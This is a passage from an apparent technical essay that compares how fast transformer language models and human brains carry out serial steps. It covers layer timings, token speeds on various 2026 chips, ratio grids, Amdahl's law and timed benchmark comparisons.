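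That agreement is almost certainly a coincidence. If the same 500 milliseconds covered the 32 layers of Llama 2, each layer would take 16 milliseconds. The delays were also more spread out at the temporal pole than in the superior temporal gyrus, so a layer would take a different amount of time in each region. Some of the activity came 100 milliseconds before the word, too early to be a response to it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that this activity reflects either a prediction of the word or what remains of the earlier context. The delays therefore don't measure how long the brain takes to carry out each layer's computation.

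Goldstein and colleagues also couldn't have seen individual 10-millisecond steps in the recordings, because they averaged the signal over 200-millisecond windows, each long enough for 20 steps. Several layers shared the same best delay. The correlation between the order of the layers and the order of their best delays doesn't depend on the number of steps. Similarly, the layers of the two Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues compared matched best at the same relative depth. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 have different numbers of layers, so they can't both match the brain step for step.

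The sequence appeared over time within a single region, rather than progressing from one region to the next. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the brain may use recurrent connections to do what a transformer does with successive layers. If so, the brain's continuous activity would have no natural boundaries to match those between layers.

*Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, describes an ongoing debate about whether language models share the brain's hierarchical computation or only produce similar behaviour. Its preprint recommends experiments that intervene in the process. Researchers can already skip a layer in a model and see which later layers change. A comparable experiment in people would briefly disrupt a language area at different times after a word begins. If disrupting an early stage changed only the brain activity that corresponds to the layers affected by skipping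 the matching model layer, this would be much better evidence of shared steps than finding that the stages occur in the same order.

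## What steps-per-second ratios show

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer processor may run at 2 gigahertz, or two billion clock cycles a second. The ratio of these rates, ten million to one, is the best-known speed comparison between machines and brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that the brain has to rely on massive parallelism because it can't quickly perform many operations in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of comparison between transistors and neurons.

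These arguments are about the limits of brains and future machines. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil replies to people who instead conclude that existing AI models already think many orders of magnitude faster than we do.

### Spikes and clock cycles

The ratio divides a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate, and neither measures serial steps. A neuron that fires once a second can pass on a signal within 10 milliseconds, so its firing rate doesn't measure how fast a signal moves along a chain of neurons. Erdil describes a version that divides 1 gigahertz by 1 to 100 spikes a second. The result ranges from ten million to a billion, although a signal takes the same time to pass from one neuron to the next at every firing rate.

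A clock cycle is also far too short for any useful part of a model's computation. Erdil's example is the A100, an NVIDIA chip that runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz. Fetching a number from the chip's fastest cache takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles. Erdil estimates 20 milliseconds per token, which is enough time for 200 of these larger multiplications in a row, or 28 million cycles. That is 50 tokens a second. If tokens and spikes are the steps, the model takes a quarter as many steps per second as a neuron that fires 200 times a second.

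Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, and that the 20 milliseconds per token explained why nobody offered them at much higher speeds. But 200 of the smallest multiplications would take only 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. The limit of 50 tokens a second therefore applied only to companies that wanted to use their chips efficiently.

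### What limits a forward pass

In Steinhardt's analysis of the same generation of chips, most of the time spent on a single input goes to reading weights from memory. A small network of 16 matrices, each with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, fills half a gigabyte. An A100 needs 330 microseconds to read those weights and 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one input, so the part of the chip that does the arithmetic is idle 99.5% of the time.

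Processing many inputs at once uses the chip more efficiently because it reads the weights only once for all of them. When the chip serves 256 users at once, with one input each, the whole network takes about 400 microseconds, a fifth longer than for a single input.

Dividing each matrix among four chips cuts the time per matrix from 25 microseconds to about 6, because each chip reads only a quarter of the weights. Smaller blocks save more time. If the blocks of weights and the batch of inputs both shrink by a factor of k in every dimension, each chip does k³ times less arithmetic but runs at only 1/k of its capacity, so the pass becomes k² times faster. Without other delays, running the chips at a tenth of their capacity would make the pass a hundred times faster. In practice, memory and network delays of 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication soon limit the speedup.

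Steinhardt estimated that a model with 160 multiplications in a row could complete a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, or 1,400 tokens a second, which is 28 times Erdil's figure. Steinhardt assumed that hundreds or thousands of chips would share the work and could complete each multiplication in 4 to 5 microseconds at reasonable efficiency, whereas Erdil allowed 100 microseconds.

Gemma 3 27B's weights, for example, take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An A100 that reads 1.5 terabytes a second needs 36 milliseconds to read them, so a single chip can't generate more than 28 tokens a second for one user. Four chips could read them in 9 milliseconds, which allows 111 tokens a second. More chips would keep reducing the reading time, but the model's 124 attention and MLP parts still have to run in order. If exchanging results after each part takes 2 microseconds, the exchanges alone take a quarter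 of a millisecond per token, which limits the model to 4,000 tokens a second however many chips it runs on.

### Token speeds in late 2026

Leading models still usually generate close to Erdil's 50 tokens a second. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes measurements for OpenAI's September 2026 model in *GPT-6 Astra* and for a model Anthropic released the same month in *Claude Fable 5.1*. As its *Comparison of Models* explains, it divides the number of tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token. The pause between tokens is therefore somewhat shorter than the table below suggests.

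Customers can also pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times faster and costs twice as much per token. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a mode that runs on NVIDIA's general-purpose Blackwell AI chips and generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard mode.

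Specialised chips are faster still. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, on Cerebras chips. Each chip is a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that the model's weights stay on the wafers, which avoids the transfers from separate memory that slow ordinary chips down.

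The highest speeds come from smaller models. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured one of these speeds with Gemma 4 31B on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX chips, with 100,000 tokens of context. Willison (2026) reports that Taalas, a Canadian hardware startup, serves Llama 3.1 8B even faster.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 20–22 ms |
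| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 55–69 | 14–18 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast on Blackwell | up to about 390 | 2.6 ms |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.3 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |

The figure for Astra Ultrafast is eight times the measured standard speed. The Groq figure may not be typical of everyday service. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that it comes from a private test before the chips' release, while the competing figures come from services anyone can use.

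Tokens per second can also exceed passes per second. NVIDIA lists speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass, among the ways to run its Groq chips. At 3.4 tokens per pass, the large model would need about 1,000 passes a second to reach 3,431 tokens a second. The gap can be even wider for text diffusion models such as Google's DiffusionGemma, which Willison timed at more than 500 tokens a second.

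If the Taalas system makes a full pass for every token, it gets through Llama's 32 layers in 59 microseconds, or 1.8 microseconds per layer. At that rate, it can write 170 tokens, each dependent on the ones before, in the 10 milliseconds a typical synaptic hop takes. Fifty tokens a second is no longer a technical limit, even for leading models. Most users still get about that speed, presumably because it's cheaper to provide.

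### A grid of ratios

The ratio of a transformer's steps per second to a brain's depends heavily on which units are counted. At 100 tokens a second, Gemma 3 27B runs 6,200 layers in sequence each second, or about 1.2 million gates if the text is at its full length. That speed is a round number for a reasonably fast service; Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 3 27B Instruct Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a measured speed of only 28.8 tokens a second. For the brain, the count per second could be 100 synaptic hops, 40 gamma cycles, 20 mental operations of 50 milliseconds each, or 8 theta cycles.

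| | 100 hops | 40 gamma cycles | 20 mental operations | 8 theta cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6,200 layers | 62 | 155 | 310 | 775 |
| 1.2 million gates | 12,000 | 29,000 | 58,000 | 146,000 |

Depending on what counts as one step, the same model on the same chips is either exactly as fast as a brain or about 150,000 times faster. Changing the hardware changes all the ratios. They run from 0.3 to 42,000 at Gemma 3 27B's measured 28.8 tokens a second, and would run from 34 to 5 million if it could match its successor's 3,431 tokens a second.

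Most of these ratios compare things that have little in common. The largest divides gates per second by theta cycles per second, but a gate combines two numbers, while a theta cycle covers an eighth of a second of activity in the whole brain. Gamma and theta cycles may not be serial steps. The 1 in the top left corner only means that a token at this speed and a hop both take 10 milliseconds.

Gates and hops become comparable if we count gates on both sides. A hop through a simple neuron with 10,000 synapses takes 16 gates that do arithmetic on two numbers, so 100 hops make 1,600 gates, and the ratio falls from 12,000 to about 730. Other kinds of gate give similar results:

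- If a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, Redwood Research's formula gives Gemma about 530,000 gates a second. The neurons take 500, so the ratio is about 1,100.
- If a gate can add any number of inputs, Gemma takes about 350,000 and the neurons 300 to 500, depending on whether we include their dendrites. The ratio is 700 to 1,200.

The complexity of the neuron affects the ratio more than the choice of gate does. If every hop were as deep as the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell, the ratio for two-number arithmetic would be about 110. So at 100 tokens a second, a signal in Gemma goes through roughly 100 to 1,200 times as many gates in sequence each second as a signal in a chain of neurons.

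Tokens and mental operations are a better match for comparing reasoning, though a written sentence is probably closer to a mental operation than a token is. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' reasoning chains average 29 tokens, so a model producing 100 tokens a second writes 3.4 sentences a second. People manage 2 to 10 chained operations a second, so the ratio of sentences to human operations is between 0.3 and 1.7. The ratio would be between 2.6 and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which produces 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

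The model passes through gates hundreds of times faster than the brain, but at the same token speed it completes reasoning steps only about as fast as the brain does. This is because it uses many more gates for each written result. Gemma sends signals through about 1,800 layers to write one sentence, whereas only about 30 hops fit into a 300-millisecond mental operation.

### The number of steps a task takes

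The time a task takes is the number of serial steps divided by the steps per second. If a model takes N_m steps at a rate of r_m, and a brain takes N_b steps at a rate of r_b, the model finishes faster by a factor of

speedup = (r_m / r_b) · (N_b / N_m)

A steps-per-second ratio supplies only the first half of this formula. It is enough only if both systems need the same number of steps, and even two runs of one transformer can need very different numbers. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which affect how long it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same speed at every setting, between 45 and 49 tokens a second. But on Artificial Analysis's standard set of tests, the model took 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest setting and 19.2 at the highest, and its score rose from 43 to 57.

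Two models can also need different numbers of tokens to produce results of the same quality. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on these tests at their highest settings, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Fable generates tokens faster, at 69 a second compared with 54 for Astra (a figure from another Artificial Analysis page). At those speeds, Fable would still take more than twice as long to finish. Since we can't tell from tokens per second which of two transformers will finish first, we are unlikely to learn from it how a transformer compares with a brain.

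A model with fewer layers writes faster but is usually less capable. Llama 3.1 8B, the fastest model in the table, is a small model from 2024 and is very unlikely to match Astra on difficult work. A reply under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of GPT-3.5, which took less time per token than the more capable GPT-4.

Clock speed can be a very misleading guide to how quickly a computer does a task. According to another reply, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to play as well. Yet those computers ran at hundreds of millions of cycles a second, over a million times the rate at which neurons spike. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov in normal play, had to run on a supercomputer.

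### When step time sets a limit

Step rates matter most for tasks that are inherently serial. If a task needs D dependent steps and each takes time t, the task takes at least D · t, whatever else the system does in parallel. Erdil's objection doesn't apply to this part of Bostrom's argument, because this part depends on how slow neurons are, not on how fast chips are.

Suppose a problem needs 100,000 dependent steps, and no neuron can do more than one of them per hop. At 100 hops a second, a brain would need at least 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. A person working through the steps consciously, at 300 milliseconds each, would need more than eight hours.

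Gemma's time depends on how many steps of the chain it can do in one pass. At 100 tokens a second, it finishes in 16 seconds if it does one step in every layer, but takes 1,000 seconds, the theoretical minimum for the brain, if it has to write a token for every step. Trained models seem to make limited use of their layers as successive steps, so the true time may well be closer to 1,000 seconds. A minimum time for the brain is therefore easier to defend than any particular speedup for the model.

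Slow steps also restrict which methods a system can use. A program that must calculate a sine in two steps needs a huge table of stored answers. With 200 steps, it can use a formula and store almost nothing. A brain that must recognise a face in a tenth of a second is in a similar position to the two-step program. A machine with faster steps might solve the same problem with a longer chain of steps and much less total work, but nobody knows how many of the brain's tasks could be done this way.

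A transformer can also gain serial speed by moving to faster chips, while the delays of human synapses, membranes and axons are more or less fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran up to 14 times faster when OpenAI moved the same model to different chips. Practice can reduce the number of steps a person needs, for example by letting them remember that 7 × 8 is 56, but it doesn't make their neurons faster.

People disagree about how much faster hardware can get. In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, the leading NVIDIA chip of the time. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

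A single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly one for each synapse in a brain by the higher estimates, would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. If every step had to wait for a signal from the far side, the chip could take at most about 300,000 steps a second. Using thousands of separate chips with their own clocks would remove the need for a common clock, but results would still take time to reach a next layer on the other side of the machine. Even 300,000 steps a second would be 3,000 times the rate of synaptic hops.

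### Timing two systems on the same task

We can avoid choosing a unit by giving two systems the same task and comparing how long they take to reach equally good results. Er reports such a test between two AI models. Cerebras gave GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Ultrafast mode, and Claude Fable 5 the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol generated tokens 11 times faster but finished the exam only 7 times faster. If nearly all the time went into generating tokens, Sol must have generated over 50% more of them than Fable.

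Cerebras sells the chips that Sol ran on and chose the competitor, so its test may not be typical. But the token ratio overstated Cerebras's own advantage in that test, and the company had no reason to invent that finding.

In a second test, Cerebras compared Sol's Ultrafast and standard modes on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality, while OpenAI describes it as up to 14 times faster than standard processing. The model and the effort setting were the same, so a difference in the number of tokens is unlikely to explain the smaller speedup on GDPval. More likely, each task includes work other than generating tokens, such as running code or opening files.

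If a fraction f of the original time goes into generating tokens, and this part becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing. With s = 14 and a speedup of 5.6, f comes out at 88%. The other 12% of the original time makes up about two-thirds of the time that remains in Ultrafast mode. Even infinitely fast tokens would speed up these tasks by less than nine times. (If the actual gain in token speed was below 14, the share of other work was smaller.)

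The total time for a task also doesn't show how much of the result comes from serial speed. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam don't depend on each other, so Cerebras could have run 2,500 copies of either model at once and finished in the time the slowest question took. If it ran them one at a time, the average time per question is more informative, at 16 seconds for Sol and 113 seconds for Fable.

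A model that finishes a task in a tenth of the time a person takes might run the same number of steps ten times faster, need a tenth as many steps, or split the work among ten copies. Faster chips would help in all three cases, but only in the third do we have reason to think more copies might help too. To find out whether they would, we would have to know which parts of the task depend on each other, and the total time doesn't show this.

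The result also applies only to the task we timed. A commenter on Erdil's post compares a person who types about one word a second with a model that writes about 20, which makes the model faster by a little over one order of magnitude. For multiplying two 32-bit numbers, the same commenter estimates that a computer is faster than a person by ten orders of magnitude or more.
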